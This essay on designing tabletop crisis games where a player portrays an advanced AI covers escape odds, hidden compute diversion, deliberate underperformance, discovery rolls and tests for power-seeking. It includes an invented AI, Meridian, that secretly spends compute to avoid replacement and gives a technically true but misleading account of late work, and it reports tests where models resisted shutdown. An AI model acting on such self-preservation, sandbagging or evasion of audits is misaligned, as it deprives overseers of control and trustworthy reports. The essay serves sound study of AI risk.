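Kokotajlo represents better judgement with undo tokens. The AI may start with none and gets one each time it improves itself. A token lets the players take back what they have just done, and several tokens together let them return to a much earlier point. Within the story, the AI foresaw that the plan would go badly and did not try it.

In theory, the effect is large. If an attempt to copy the AI out of the company has a 30% chance of success, two tokens allow up to three attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Eight tokens would raise it to 96%.

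When other people play the humans, taking a move back is awkward. The person playing the president has already watched the escape fail and will be suspicious for the rest of the afternoon. Going back several turns would make everyone replay an hour of the game. A preview avoids both problems. The AI player shows the plan to the umpire, who rolls the dice in private. If the plan would fail, the player can spend a token to withdraw it before anyone else hears of it.

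Previews work for firewalls and stock markets, because the umpire decides how those behave, but not for an attempt to win over the chief executive, where the umpire would have to guess what the person in that seat will say. Extra dice are cruder but quicker. If the umpire rolls six-sided dice and counts a five or six as a success, rolling three dice instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from a third to 70%.

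A preview can also give away too much. If the umpire explains that the escape would fail because the engineers inspect outgoing traffic on Fridays, the AI player learns a fact about the company. The AI might have worked this out from the engineers' calendars, or it might have had no way of knowing. Other failures are bad luck, such as an engineer happening to stay late, and avoiding them would take foreknowledge that intelligence can't provide. The umpire should therefore let a token undo only the failures that the AI could have predicted from what it knew.

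### Why retries run out

The 66% is right only if the three attempts are independent, and attempts at the same task rarely are. Suppose the AI can escape only if the company's network has a certain flaw, and there is a 40% chance that it does. With the flaw present, each attempt works 75% of the time. One attempt still succeeds 30% of the time (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3), but three attempts succeed only 39% of the time. No number of tokens can raise the chance above 40%, because every attempt fails if the flaw is absent.

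Players can get round this by trying a different plan after each failure, but they will usually have tried their best idea first. If three unrelated plans have chances of 30%, 20% and 10%, at least one will work about half the time. The tokens also don't give the player new ideas, and having better ideas than the player may be the AI's main advantage.

The tokens work like a handicap in sport. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016) lists handicaps in Go and golf among the friendly games that experts play with novices. A handicap can bring a weekend golfer's score level with a professional's, but the golfer still can't play the professional's shots. Similarly, tokens can make the AI in a game succeed as often as the designer thinks a superintelligence would, but a person still has to think of its plans. This is enough for organisers who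 want to see how a government copes after an AI has escaped, but it tells them very little about how a superintelligence would escape.

Organisers can widen the search by keeping ideas from earlier games. Kokotajlo hoped that a library of tested scenarios would build up, each becoming harder for the AI as its players found better strategies. Organisers of a crisis game could keep a similar file and give each new AI player the best plans of the previous 20 AI players. The new player would start with more ideas than one person is likely to have in an afternoon, though people who have played before may recognise some of them.

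### Copies and crowds

Sending players to separate rooms shows what the AI loses when someone isolates a copy, but it doesn't show how much work many copies can do. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 has 200,000 copies. Even if each worked no faster than a person, together they would do 50,000 years of work in a three-month round.

That is far more than the 12.5 years of a single fast mind, but many copies and one fast mind are useful for different things. Many copies could read a ministry's entire archive in a day or advise every member of a parliament at once, but they could not speed up a proof in which each step depends on the one before. A designer might therefore let the number of copies determine how many projects the AI can run at once, and its speed determine how far each one gets. Making the player divide a fixed stock of computing power between copies and speed would add a real decision without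 much bookkeeping.

A commenter on The Endgame, the megagame with a three-person AI team, suggested having an online audience play the AI. Viewers would work together through a chat channel and handle far more information than the people in the room. They could follow many things at once, much as an AI running many copies of itself could, and search more widely for plans. If each of 100 viewers has an independent 1% chance of spotting a particular weakness in the humans' defences, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

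Somebody then has to notice that message among the hundreds of others. The viewers' ideas are also unlikely to be independent if most viewers have read the same forecasts and seen the same films. A small team could sort the suggestions, but the AI's judgement would then be no better than the team's. Any player with a phone could also follow the AI's planning. A crowd suits a public event better than a closed session for officials.

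### A game in which every player is the AI

Kokotajlo's role-playing idea later became The Treacherous Turn, an open-source game that began as a training project he mentored.

Kokotajlo wanted to replace the usual role-playing statistics, such as strength, with ones suited to an AI, such as skill at hacking and at understanding people. The published game uses "theories", fields in which the AI can specialise. The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* (2023) page lists physical, agentic and epistemic theory for the AI in the introductory scenario. The names suggest skill with the material world, other minds and knowledge. This AI has no digital theory, although many of the obstacles it meets are digital. An early version of the scenario put it in a nursing home, looking for a way onto the internet. An AI that understands people better than computers would presumably need to get a nurse or a resident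 to help.

A crisis game can reproduce this unevenness by scoring the AI separately in each field, so that its player has to work around a weakness. With a single score for intelligence, the umpire may be tempted to let the AI do everything well. Separate scores also let the human players discover what the AI is good and bad at. A company that finds out its AI is poor at hacking but very good at reading people should worry less about its firewall and more about who is allowed to talk to the AI.

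The AI improves through upgrades and insights, which belong to particular specialisations. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Web Tool* page, each player typically controls one specialisation and manages its details. This gives teammates something to disagree about, because each develops a different part of the AI. The division may suit an AI made of specialised systems better than one made of identical copies.

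Computing power is the main resource the tool tracks. In "long mode", players spend compute points on computational actions, and the tool records when each is complete. Budgeting the AI's work this way fits a crisis game more easily than pausing does, because nobody has to wait while the AI thinks. In the tool's log, players mark in green the plans they carried out. In an exploratory game, the plans the AI player dropped may be as interesting as those carried out.

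The introductory scenario starts in a stage called "Confinement", so the AI must gain a good deal of power before it can threaten anyone. Hafer (2026), in *Artificial Imperium*, reviews a computer game from a different team, *Heart of the Machine*, which links power to hardware more directly. The player is a newly conscious AI who becomes more intelligent by taking over processing power. The obvious way to counter such an AI is to take its processors away.

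The Treacherous Turn also has an advantage unrelated to its rules. Several people plan for the AI while a single umpire thinks for all the humans, so the AI's side really does think more than its opponents. In a typical crisis game, one AI player faces ten or so people who can all plot at once. Without help from the rules, that player will probably overlook more than they do.

### Bringing in a better player

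Kokotajlo's other idea is a version of StarCraft in which a player can build a supercomputer to summon someone more skilled, which avoids having to simulate intelligence. The game picks the newcomer from online players at a higher skill level. The newcomer can then build a supercomputer and bring in someone better still.

Each player can also build alignment research centres. A newcomer is likely to be unaligned by default, but each centre its creator has built lowers the chance. Centres use up resources, so a player who is losing will be tempted to skip them, summon help immediately and surround the supercomputer with tanks. The tanks stop being enough protection once the newcomer gets hold of a unit that can build a second supercomputer elsewhere. A creator who withholds such units is safer but gets much less help.

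This arrangement can produce a plan that the weaker player would never have thought of, which tokens cannot do. However, the organisers need to know who the better player is. Online StarCraft has a large pool of players whose skill can be compared, while crisis games have nothing similar. The organisers can still give the AI to their most experienced player and the human roles to newcomers, rather than giving the AI to whoever is free.

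Isaksen and colleagues use the same kind of comparison. They consider it very hard to reason directly about minds far superior to ours, so they look at how adults play with children, experts with novices, and people with animals. A veteran facing novices is probably the widest gap that organisers can create in a room of adults. But both sides are human and know roughly the same world, so this may be a fair model of an AI slightly above human level but a poor one of an AI far beyond it.

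Kokotajlo acknowledged a flaw in his scoring, which treats losing to a human rival as just as bad as losing to an unaligned newcomer. He thought that in reality almost any human victory would be much better than an unaligned AI's. A more accurate rule would let all the original players win if any of them built an aligned AI, but he expected that version to be boring.

### Powers that grow during the game

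A player whose AI improves every round needs to know what each improvement allows. Organisers can publish a ladder of capability levels before play. The invented example below ties each level to some of the mechanics already described.

| Level | Hacking | Persuasion | Previews per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As good as a skilled professional | As good as a skilled negotiator | None |
| 2 | Finds unknown flaws in most commercial software | Better than any negotiator, given several conversations | One |
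| 3 | Enters any network with an outside connection | Better than any negotiator in a single conversation | Three |

With a ladder, the AI player and the umpire do not have to argue each time about what the AI can do, but the organisers have to commit to a view of how AI will develop. In one report on a tabletop game about AI, events depended heavily on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion appeared. A reader of that report liked the idea of rolling dice to choose among several plausible paths. An organiser could do this by drawing a separate level for each field at the start of a round, so that the AI might reach level 3 in hacking while staying at level 1 in persuasion.

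The game designer who suggested that The Endgame's AI players might begin as spectators had a similar progression in mind. In that design, each new model earns money for the company that trains it but may turn out to be dangerous. As the models improve, the AI players learn to mount cyberattacks and persuade people, then gain control of money, computing power and eventually military units. In the late stages, the AI is almost unstoppable unless the whole world stops everything else to fight it. The designer thought an even contest from the first turn would be boring and misleading, because the danger is that an AI overtakes people before they notice.

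Simple doubling produces that effect. If the AI's strength starts at 1 and doubles every round while the humans stay at 20, the AI still looks beatable at 16 in the fifth round but reaches 32 in the sixth. Unless the players can slow or stop the doubling, they are bound to lose. The designer should therefore tie the AI's growth to things the players control, such as whether a company trains the next model or whether a treaty limits the AI's computing power.

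The designer also wanted to keep the AI's actual capabilities private. The organisers can still publish the ladder, as long as they don't announce which level the AI has reached. The human players then know what to look for, and the AI can gain by deliberately performing below its level in a test.

An AI player who spends the early rounds as a spectator can learn who trusts whom and which promises the human players have already broken, and has an hour to plan before anyone is paying attention. Growth in stages also partly addresses an objection from a reader of Kokotajlo's proposal, who doubted that a cleverer opponent would be any fun because the players would only lose. With a slow start, the humans have several rounds in which they could still prevent that.

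### Expert advisers

A game's rules can give characters some of a superintelligence's knowledge. In *Theogenesis*, a role-playing scenario about superintelligent AIs, the characters speak virtually every language and have expert knowledge of every scientific subject. Kroll wrote it for four players and one umpire, who cover 200 years of history in four to five hours. The players act out short scenes in which their AIs face a dilemma, and between scenes they and the umpire describe together how humanity has developed.

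A crisis game needs more detail than that. If the AI player uses "expert knowledge" to disrupt a port, the other players still need to know which cranes have stopped. Advisers sitting near the umpire, such as a network engineer, a diplomat and a biologist, could help by giving the AI player two-minute answers about how to do something and what traces it would leave. Together they would provide some of the breadth that *Theogenesis* grants by rule.

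They also bring the limits of their professions. When an engineer says a system is secure, she means that no one she knows could break into it, but an AI at level 3 of the ladder is supposed to be better than anyone she knows. The umpire learns more by asking her what would have to be true for the attack to work. She might answer that the attacker would need a flaw in one particular program, and the umpire can then decide how likely an AI of that level is to find one.

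### When the umpire supplies the means

At high capability levels, the person playing the AI can state an aim without giving a method. For example, the player writes, "By the end of the round, the defence minister trusts me more than his own staff," and the umpire decides how the AI managed it. Role-players do the same with magic, since nobody expects a person playing a wizard to know a working spell. This way, the AI isn't limited to methods the player can think of. It is also the quickest way to handle 12.5 years of planning in a half-hour round.

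The umpire's beliefs about intelligence then determine what the AI can achieve in the game. Suppose a takeover requires five aims to succeed in turn. An umpire who thinks a superintelligence can do nearly anything might give each an 80% chance, so the takeover works about 33% of the time. An umpire who thinks the world is too messy for even a brilliant planner might give each a 20% chance, so the takeover works about once in 3,000 games, even if the players make exactly the same decisions. If the organisers then reported that a misaligned AI could or could not take over the world, they would be reporting what their umpire already believed.

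The same thing can happen without an umpire's ruling. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a Washington exercise in which the players expected the AI that survived their shutdown to expand its power by persuasion, by hacking or by "something we'd never even think of". Nobody had to work out what that would be, so the AI's expected victory rested on the players' shared belief. Another part of the account depends more on what they did. When they shut everything down, they also switched off the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one. A real government could learn from that mistake, although whether the other AIs would have won is again a matter of opinion.

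Scepticism is no safer as a default. If the umpire demands a detailed, workable method for every move, the AI will be limited to what one person can explain in a few minutes, and the humans will look safer than they may be. Some caution is still justified, at least about the AI's ability to predict people. Isaksen and colleagues suggest that superintelligences might find it as hard to predict human behaviour in detail as we find it to predict the behaviour of much simpler organisms. That would count against letting the AI foresee everything the president says, but the umpire can't derive a percentage chance from it.

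Organisers can keep the convenience of this approach and limit the damage. The umpire can be lenient about minor aims but ask the AI's player to name a method for any aim that would decide the game. A named method also gives the players in human roles something to investigate. For example, if the AI won a minister's trust by writing his speeches, his staff may find the drafts. Someone other than the umpire can set the odds for each capability level before play, so that nobody adjusts them to suit the plot.

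After the game, the organisers can also rerun the decisive rulings with the odds that a more sceptical and a more credulous umpire would have set. If the takeover fails at odds of 20% and succeeds at 80%, the result depends on the game's assumption about how much intelligence can achieve. If the humans lose at both settings because they gave the AI control of the power grid in the second turn, that mistake matters whichever umpire is right.

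## What can the AI player see and do each turn?

Capability levels set how well an AI can do something, but the umpire also needs to know what the AI has found out and whom it can reach. A persuasive AI has many chances to win a minister's trust if it drafts his speeches, but none if it has no connection to his office.

### What the AI knows

Wargame Developments (2019), a society of wargame designers, defines a closed game in its handbook as one in which players see and know only what someone in their position reasonably would. It adds that this seems obvious but is "ignored in many game designs". In a partly closed game, players may, for example, see where every unit is on a map but not how strong it is.

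The AI player in a crisis game learns mostly from the AI's work, the people it advises and the news. If the AI does a company's research, its player knows which experiments it has run and probably when the company means to train the next model. The player does not automatically know what the directors said over dinner or what the safety team will test next week. The company's players should decide at the start how much the AI may read, and the umpire should give their choice a drawback. Keeping the AI out of internal messages might slow research by a fifth, because the AI could no longer detect two teams repeating each other's work.

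An AI adviser learns from its users' questions as well as from what they tell it. If a president asks how fast the government could disconnect the largest data centres, the question suggests that the government may be considering it. The designer has to decide whether the copy of the AI advising the president can pass this on to the copies at the company. If the government runs its adviser on separate servers, the AI player has to keep track of what the adviser knows separately from what the company's copies know. A card for each copy, listing what it knows, will help.

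The AI also sees the umpire's public bulletins, as long as it has access to current news. Umpires often announce the results of secret actions to the whole room to save time, and the AI player should ignore these results unless the AI had some other way to find out.

### The player's ears are not the AI's

A common mistake is to let the AI know everything said at the table. When Adler played the AI, the president and his chief of staff sat directly across from him. Anyone in that seat will overhear plans that the AI has no means of knowing.

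If the AI's player can hear the whole table, the AI has perfect surveillance that nobody can detect or switch off. The human players cannot plan against it, and readers of the game's record will credit the AI with foresight when its player had overheard the other players' plans. The possibility that a capable AI could listen through the players' phones does not justify this, because listening in would be a secret act that takes effort, can fail and may come to light.

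Some games deliberately let one side see more than the other. Wargame Developments mentions a Vietnam game in which the American forces moved on a large table that the Viet Cong players could see, while the Viet Cong forces moved on a smaller one. This suits guerrillas who live among the people they are watching. A designer who wants an AI that monitors everyone's communications can write the same advantage into the rules, and should then tell the human players that the AI may be listening.

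In other games, the easiest remedy is to send the AI player out of the room during private conversations. Contrary Research runs a simulation inspired by *AI 2027* in which five teams talk openly, then hold private conversations, then submit one to three secret actions each on their own devices. An AI player could stay for the open talks, as if following the speeches on television, and leave before the private ones unless somebody wanted to consult the AI. All the teams' actions take effect together, which matters for an AI player too, because an AI that gives its orders after hearing everyone else's will always seem one step ahead.

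Large games can give the AI player a liaison umpire, who turns the player's intentions into orders for the other umpires to rule on and reports back the results. Wargame Developments calls a good liaison umpire priceless and a bad one a disaster. A game for a dozen people can do without one if the AI player has to tell the umpire how the AI learned a fact before using it.

The AI player may also know too little, because they have read only a two-page brief and the AI has read all of the company's code. So the player should be able to ask the umpire for any fact in the AI's files without using up an action. For example, they could ask whether the company has reserved computers for training a successor.

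Hindsight is harder to remove. A player who has read *AI 2027* knows roughly when the company in the forecast becomes suspicious of its AI. Wargame designers sometimes deal with this by disguising the scenario. Most players would know that Japanese torpedo bombers sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales*, so one game turned it into an Italian battleship off an invaded colony. An organiser could likewise rename the companies and change the order of some events.

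### Six classes of action

Some wargames give players a fixed list of moves, while most tabletop exercises let them do anything that would be possible in real life. A fixed list limits the AI to what the designer thought of, but without one the umpire has to work out each time who needs to agree to an action and who hears about it. A compromise is to let the AI player word actions freely but assign each one to a class.

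| Class | Example | Whose consent it needs | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Tells the president which treaty terms China might accept | Nobody's, but someone has to be listening | Whoever receives the advice |
| Doing assigned research | Improves the training of the next model | The company's, since it assigns the work | The company |
| Asking for resources | Requests more computing power | Whoever controls the resource | Whoever receives the request |
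| Refusing | Declines to train a successor | Nobody's | Whoever gave the order |
| Bargaining | Offers to resume work if the company promises to keep its weights | The other party's | The parties to the deal |
| Acting without authorisation | Tries to keep access that the company has withdrawn | Nobody's | The umpire alone, unless someone discovers it |

Advice should not count towards the AI's limit on actions, since the other players can also talk as much as they like. It has no effect until a human acts on it. Researchers have proposed a chess experiment that isolates this kind of influence. A player chooses between moves suggested by two advisers, one of whom secretly wants the player to lose. The bad adviser cannot move the pieces, so it has to make a losing move look attractive. An AI player who advises the president is in the same position, and the person playing the president should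 be free to ignore the advice. The umpire should not announce that the AI has convinced the president unless the players agreed beforehand to a rule for superhuman persuasion.

When the AI is assigned research, its player must state privately how hard the AI is trying. Full effort needs no ruling. If the AI secretly does worse work than it could, this counts as an unauthorised act, even though the company sees only an ordinary report.

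The AI loses little by refusing openly and can set the humans back a long way, which is why AI players in the AI Futures Project's games have used refusal so effectively. Refusal will always work unless the company has an alternative, such as falling back on an older model. If that cuts the multiplier on research progress from 3 to 1.5, a three-month round yields four and a half months of progress instead of nine. The company's players can then decide whether the AI's cooperation is worth what it wants in return.

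Bargaining works only if each side controls something the other wants. The AI can offer work, information or a promise, and the humans can offer computing power, a role in decisions or a guarantee about retraining. The umpire should write down the terms, because the two sides will remember them differently an hour later, but should let either side break them.

One party may authorise an action that another has not. For example, the president might tell the AI to report on the company's private plans without the company's consent. The umpire can then treat the report as open to the president but secret from the company, and give the company a chance of finding out. The AI player should also check the brief, since an AI that follows a model spec may put its developer's instructions first.

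To act in secret, the player should tell the umpire what the act is meant to achieve, which people or equipment it depends on, and who might notice. A general description is enough for the umpire to judge whether the plan is plausible and what traces it might leave. Working technical instructions would slow the game without improving that judgement.

### Limits on the AI

The Endgame gave its teams no budgets, so players could not tell how much the game master would let them do in a turn. This problem is worse for an AI player than for a team playing a government, because an AI with thousands of copies could plausibly attempt thousands of things, and the game master has time to rule on two or three.

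Published games allow few actions per turn. According to the players' slides for Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, each team takes two actions per round, and at least one must be public. An AI player could also have two actions, with at least one visible to its developers. They would then get some evidence about the AI every round, even if it was hiding most of its plans. In a NATO exercise reported by George Mason University, a language model playing Russia had to make one national decision per turn, with linked actions, within set constraints. The same format would let an AI player combine the work of many copies into one plan that the umpire can judge as a whole.

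Computing power is a second limit. In Intelligence Rising, each team must assign all its researchers every turn. If the company must assign all its computing power in the same way, the AI has no spare capacity and must take computing power from its assigned work for any private project. Say the company gives it 80 units for research and it diverts eight. Research then falls 10% short of expectations. The players may blame bad luck, but they can also investigate the shortfall.

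The AI also depends on people and physical equipment. It can design a better chip in an afternoon of game time, but a factory has to make the chip and somebody has to install it. Before ruling on an action, the umpire should ask which people or machines the AI needs and whether the other players have left them available. A limit like this could have helped the players in the Washington exercise that *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes. If actions depended on computing power, the AI that survived their shutdown on a few computers would get perhaps one action every few turns until it found more machines. The players who expected it to outmanoeuvre them were assuming that it could plan well on very little hardware. They may have been right, but under such a rule they would have had to state that assumption before play.

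Secret acts also need a separate dice roll for discovery, since a plan can succeed and still come to light. If the AI attempts one secret act in each of six rounds, and each has a 15% chance of discovery, it gets through the game unnoticed about 38% of the time. With two secret acts per round, that falls to 14%. An AI player who knows these odds has a reason to save secret acts for what matters, as a cautious schemer presumably would.

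When the humans discover something the AI has done, the umpire should usually give them a clue and let them interpret it. "An employee received an unusual request" gives the players in the company something to argue about, while "the AI tried to escape" leaves them little to interpret. The umpire should also include some clues that have innocent explanations. If every odd report turns out to be the AI's doing, the players will soon treat any computer fault as proof that the AI is working against them.

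### Ruling on what nobody else has heard

Matrix games, in which players argue for what should happen, offer a quick way to set the odds. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) describes a version in which a player states an event and gives reasons why it might happen, and the other players give reasons why it might not. The player then rolls two six-sided dice, adds one for each strong reason for the event and subtracts one for each strong reason against. The event happens if the total is seven or more. The chance is 58.3% when the strong reasons are evenly balanced and 27.8% when there are two more against than for.

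Mouat thinks that a sensible argument should succeed automatically if nobody challenges it. This works for the AI's open actions, but the other players cannot challenge a secret act without hearing about it, so the AI's most dangerous plans would face the least resistance. Someone on the umpire's side has to give the reasons against secret acts, preferably an assistant who has no part in planning the story.

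Mouat notes that after the roll, those reasons explain why an action failed. In a game with a hidden AI, they also suggest what evidence the failure leaves behind. If one reason was that an engineer had to approve the plan, a failed roll means the engineer refused a strange request and may mention it if anyone asks.

### What the humans can ask and test

A human player can ask the AI anything, and the AI player answers in character. The AI may lie if its brief permits lying, so conversation alone will rarely expose it. The umpire also has to give the humans evidence that the AI player does not control.

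The company's players could use one of their actions to run a test. They say what situation they will create and what behaviour would worry them. The umpire then hands the AI player a slip describing the situation, without indicating whether it is real, and asks what the AI does. If the umpire sometimes uses the same kind of slip for real events, the AI player faces roughly the uncertainty that a model would. A very capable AI may recognise a test, so the umpire can roll beforehand to decide whether it does and, if so, add a line to the slip telling the AI player. The umpire gives the company the result without any commentary from the AI player.

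This procedure still depends on the company choosing a useful test. In "Optimal China", the companies failed to detect a power-seeking AI because they tested for outrageous acts that it would never have committed. An AI that was content with its position would also have passed, so the companies could not have distinguished the two by running the same tests 100 times.

A better test for that AI would have been to offer it more authority by legitimate means. Suppose a power-seeking AI accepts an unnecessary increase in its authority half the time, and a contented one accepts a quarter of the time because the offer looks helpful. If the company starts at even odds, one acceptance raises the chance that the AI seeks power to two in three. Three acceptances in three independent tests raise it to eight in nine, or about 89%. The company still cannot be certain, and it has used three actions that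 it could have put into research.

The umpire should not suggest this test to the company. It is fairer to ask "What result would make you stop?" before every test, because players who answer "an attempt to hurt someone" may notice for themselves how much they would miss. The umpire also has to decide whether such a test can exist. The participant in "Optimal China" pointed out that real tests for power-seeking are hard to build. Letting the company run one in an afternoon makes the game easier for the human players. Making them spend a full turn building the test, with some chance that it does not work, would be closer to the participant's view.

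Other players learn a test result only if whoever ran the test shares it, and the company's chief executive, in a race, may prefer to keep it quiet. Wargame Developments describes a committee game about a fictional country, Ruritania, in which each player headed a service or department and had private orders to give it the leading role in a war. The players withheld information that the others needed, and by the end were so eager for an agreement that they ignored fatal flaws in the plan. Players in an AI game can easily do the same without any help from the AI. Designers who want the government to have a chance can give it an inspector with a right to see the company's tests.

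### One turn for Meridian

This invented example uses the version of the AI Meridian that counts only its present weights as itself. As before, it wants above all to survive and cannot lie to its developers. Its capability level is middling, so it does research better than most people but can't win over a stranger in one conversation. In the fourth turn, which represents three months, Meridian may take two actions, at least one of them visible to the company, and has 80 units of computing power for research.

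| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| What Meridian sees | From its work, it knows that the company will start training a replacement next turn. The president has asked it how a six-month pause would affect the American lead. The news reports a new Chinese data centre. |
| What it may do | It can advise freely. Its two actions can be research, a request for resources, a refusal, an offer or a secret act. |
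| What it declares | It advises the president to accept the pause, because nobody has tested the replacement. Its visible action is to prepare data for the replacement. Privately, it tells the umpire that it is using eight units of computing power on a plan to stay in service. |
| What the umpire rules | The advice needs no roll, because the president's player decides. The data is 10% behind schedule. The secret plan fails, and nobody discovers it directly. |

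The umpire's assistant sets the odds for the secret plan, adding one to the roll because Meridian knows the company's systems well and subtracting two because the company keeps records of its computing power and an employee would have to approve part of the plan. Meridian needs at least an eight on the dice, a 42% chance, and its player rolls a six. The umpire decides that the employee turned down the request and gave it little thought.

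Meridian gives the president good advice, but an aligned AI might have given the same advice, so the president can't learn much about Meridian's goals from it. The company has more evidence. Its players ask why the data is late, and Meridian replies that the work took longer than planned. This is true, because Meridian had a tenth less computing power for the work. The players accept the answer and don't look at the records.

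During the private talks, the AI player overhears the chief of staff tell the president that an auditor will examine the company's computing records next turn. Meridian has no way of learning this, so its player doesn't act on it and sets aside another eight units for a second attempt. In the fifth turn, the auditor finds both sets of missing units.

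## Can people convincingly play a non-human strategist?

A player can follow every instruction in a brief like Meridian's and still think as they normally would. How much that matters depends on what organisers mean by a convincing AI. They may have either of two aims, and a performance can achieve one without the other. They may want the other players to believe in the character, so that the president hesitates before trusting it, or they may want the AI to behave much as a real system with those goals and powers would.

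Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, a review of role-play as a way to forecast decisions, calls the two senses face validity and predictive validity. One of his examples of face validity is an experiment in which observers could not tell hypnotised people from people pretending to be hypnotised. Those observers at least saw real cases. Nobody in an AI game has met a superhuman AI, so the other players can only compare the performance with their own idea of one. A player who talks in a polite, even tone and mentions "my training" will sound right to most of them, but that is no evidence of whether such an AI would accept a pause.

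Role-play can also seem unrealistic and turn out to be accurate. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an exercise at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, in which executives played the managers of competing generating companies to predict how those competitors would behave in a new wholesale market. The executives acted so differently from how they expected the competitors to act that they ignored the result. A general manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it. Other participants' disbelief is therefore weak evidence that a player got the AI wrong, though the participant in an AI Futures Project game who thought the AI's refusal to work was unrealistic may have been right.

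### What a person can work out about an AI

The best argument for human players is that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so a player can reason about them without sharing the AI's final aim or knowing what it is like to have it. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems will achieve less if the company switches it off next month, and could do more with twice the computing power. A player can start from the goal, ask what the AI needs and who could take it away, and plan from there. Lawyers reason this way when they represent clients whose interests they don't share.

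Such reasoning has had some success. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 414*, reports tests by Palisade Research in which AI models prevented their own shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. Palisade believed that nobody had observed this before, and noted that researchers had predicted it long ago because an AI that is switched off cannot achieve its goal. Those researchers had no such system to study when they made the prediction. However, the tests do not establish that the models acted for the predicted reason. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks might teach it to work around any interruption without giving it a goal of survival.

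Players also pursue some of these goals without being told to. In *Intelligence Rising*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the pursuit of resources among the patterns that recurred across their games. Teams opened research centres abroad, eased visas for researchers and invested in chip factories. They were playing governments and companies in a game that rewards resources, so this is evidence about the strategies people think of, and only indirectly about AI.

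The argument also covers only an AI's aims, not how it would pursue them. An AI that wants to avoid shutdown might bargain openly, flatter its developers or simply do excellent work, so a player who correctly identifies that aim could still get every move wrong.

### Tests of role-play in human conflicts

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong have come closest to testing whether role-players act as the people they represent would. They took real conflicts, disguised the names and compared several ways of predicting what the parties decided. Some participants read a description of the conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Others took the roles of the parties and acted out the dispute, and the researchers used their decision as the forecast.

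Green's 2002 study used six conflicts. Students and others using only their own judgement were right in 28% of 207 forecasts, and 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, were right in 37% of 99. Role-plays with 933 participants produced 158 forecasts, of which 64% were right. Critics suggested that the choice of conflicts might have put the game theorists at a disadvantage. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore combined five of the earlier conflicts, those in which the parties had interacted, with three new ones of the kinds that game theorists prefer to work on. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

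| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students playing the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' union and the government, over funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales deal | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Two telephone companies, over a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
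| Managers of a steel company, over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee and employer, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Syria and Iraq, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts, although they were students who presumably had no experience of roles such as leading a military dictatorship. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and those with more experience 29%. Green and Armstrong also asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts what accuracy they expected. They expected game theorists to do better than role-players, with median answers of 50% and 40%.

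The result most directly relevant to an AI player comes from people who only imagined themselves in a role. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to imagine themselves as the other parties in nine conflicts and predict the decisions. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the roles with one another were right 60% of the time.

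Interaction therefore helped a great deal more than thinking hard about another party's position, which added almost nothing. Armstrong's explanation is that one side's offer provokes a reply, which provokes another, and nobody can work through many of these exchanges in their head. Each role-player only has to decide how to respond to the latest move.

These were real conflicts that had already ended, and researchers may be drawn to cases with surprising outcomes, which would make ordinary judgement look worse than it is. Green checked for this bias by comparing the four of the eight conflicts that the game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-play cut the error by 49% for the easiest four and 45% for the hardest four, so he found no sign of the bias. Still, much of this evidence comes from the same two researchers, and eight or nine conflicts is a small sample.

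### Why the results transfer poorly to an AI

A student who plays a nurses' representative gets a description of about a page, the length Armstrong recommends. The student fills in the rest from their own experience, such as irritation at a low offer or reluctance to back down in front of colleagues. Real representatives are human too, so most of what the student adds is roughly right. Someone playing an AI also fills the gaps in the brief from their own experience, but there is much less reason to expect an AI to react as they would.

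Armstrong advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, but the little evidence he found suggests that casting is not critical. According to one review of political role-plays, experts and novices produced similar results. But these studies only compared groups of people playing human roles, so they don't show whether casting matters when the party has no body or childhood and can run as 1,000 copies.

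Playing an AI also differs from Green's experiments in other ways. Green could check each forecast against what had happened, but nobody can check a portrayal of an AI that does not exist. His participants chose from a handful of decisions, and an AI player has no fixed list of options. Role-play also loses its advantage as the number of parties grows. Washington and Lee University in Virginia has held mock party conventions since 1908 to predict presidential candidates, and it named 13 of 18 correctly up to 1984. In the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the convention and the polls were each right eight times. The AI Futures Project's exercise has many roles, so it is closer to a convention than to a pay dispute between two sides.

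Armstrong would run about ten sessions, five with each of two descriptions of the situation, and treat the share that end in a strike as the probability of a strike. But most organisers of an AI game run it once with a given set of players and goals.

The AI games fit his conditions well in one respect. He recommends role-play for large changes because experts' experience is of little use there, and Avin and colleagues cite this among their reasons for using role-play to explore the future of AI. This is a fair reason to prefer a game to an expert's unaided opinion, but the game can still be unreliable. Even with human roles, nearly four in ten of Green's role-play forecasts were wrong, including seven in ten for the artists' dispute.

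Organisers can tell role-players to do what they themselves would do in the role, or what they think the real person would do. An experiment by Kipper and Har-Even found that the two instructions can lead to substantially different results. Armstrong suggests running some sessions each way and having less confidence in the forecast where the results differ. The organisers of an AI game could do the same by asking one player, "These are your goals. What do you do?" and another, "What would an AI with these goals do?" If the first accepts an audit and the second evades it, the wording has probably shaped the AI's conduct more than its goals have.

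### Playing a president of the other party

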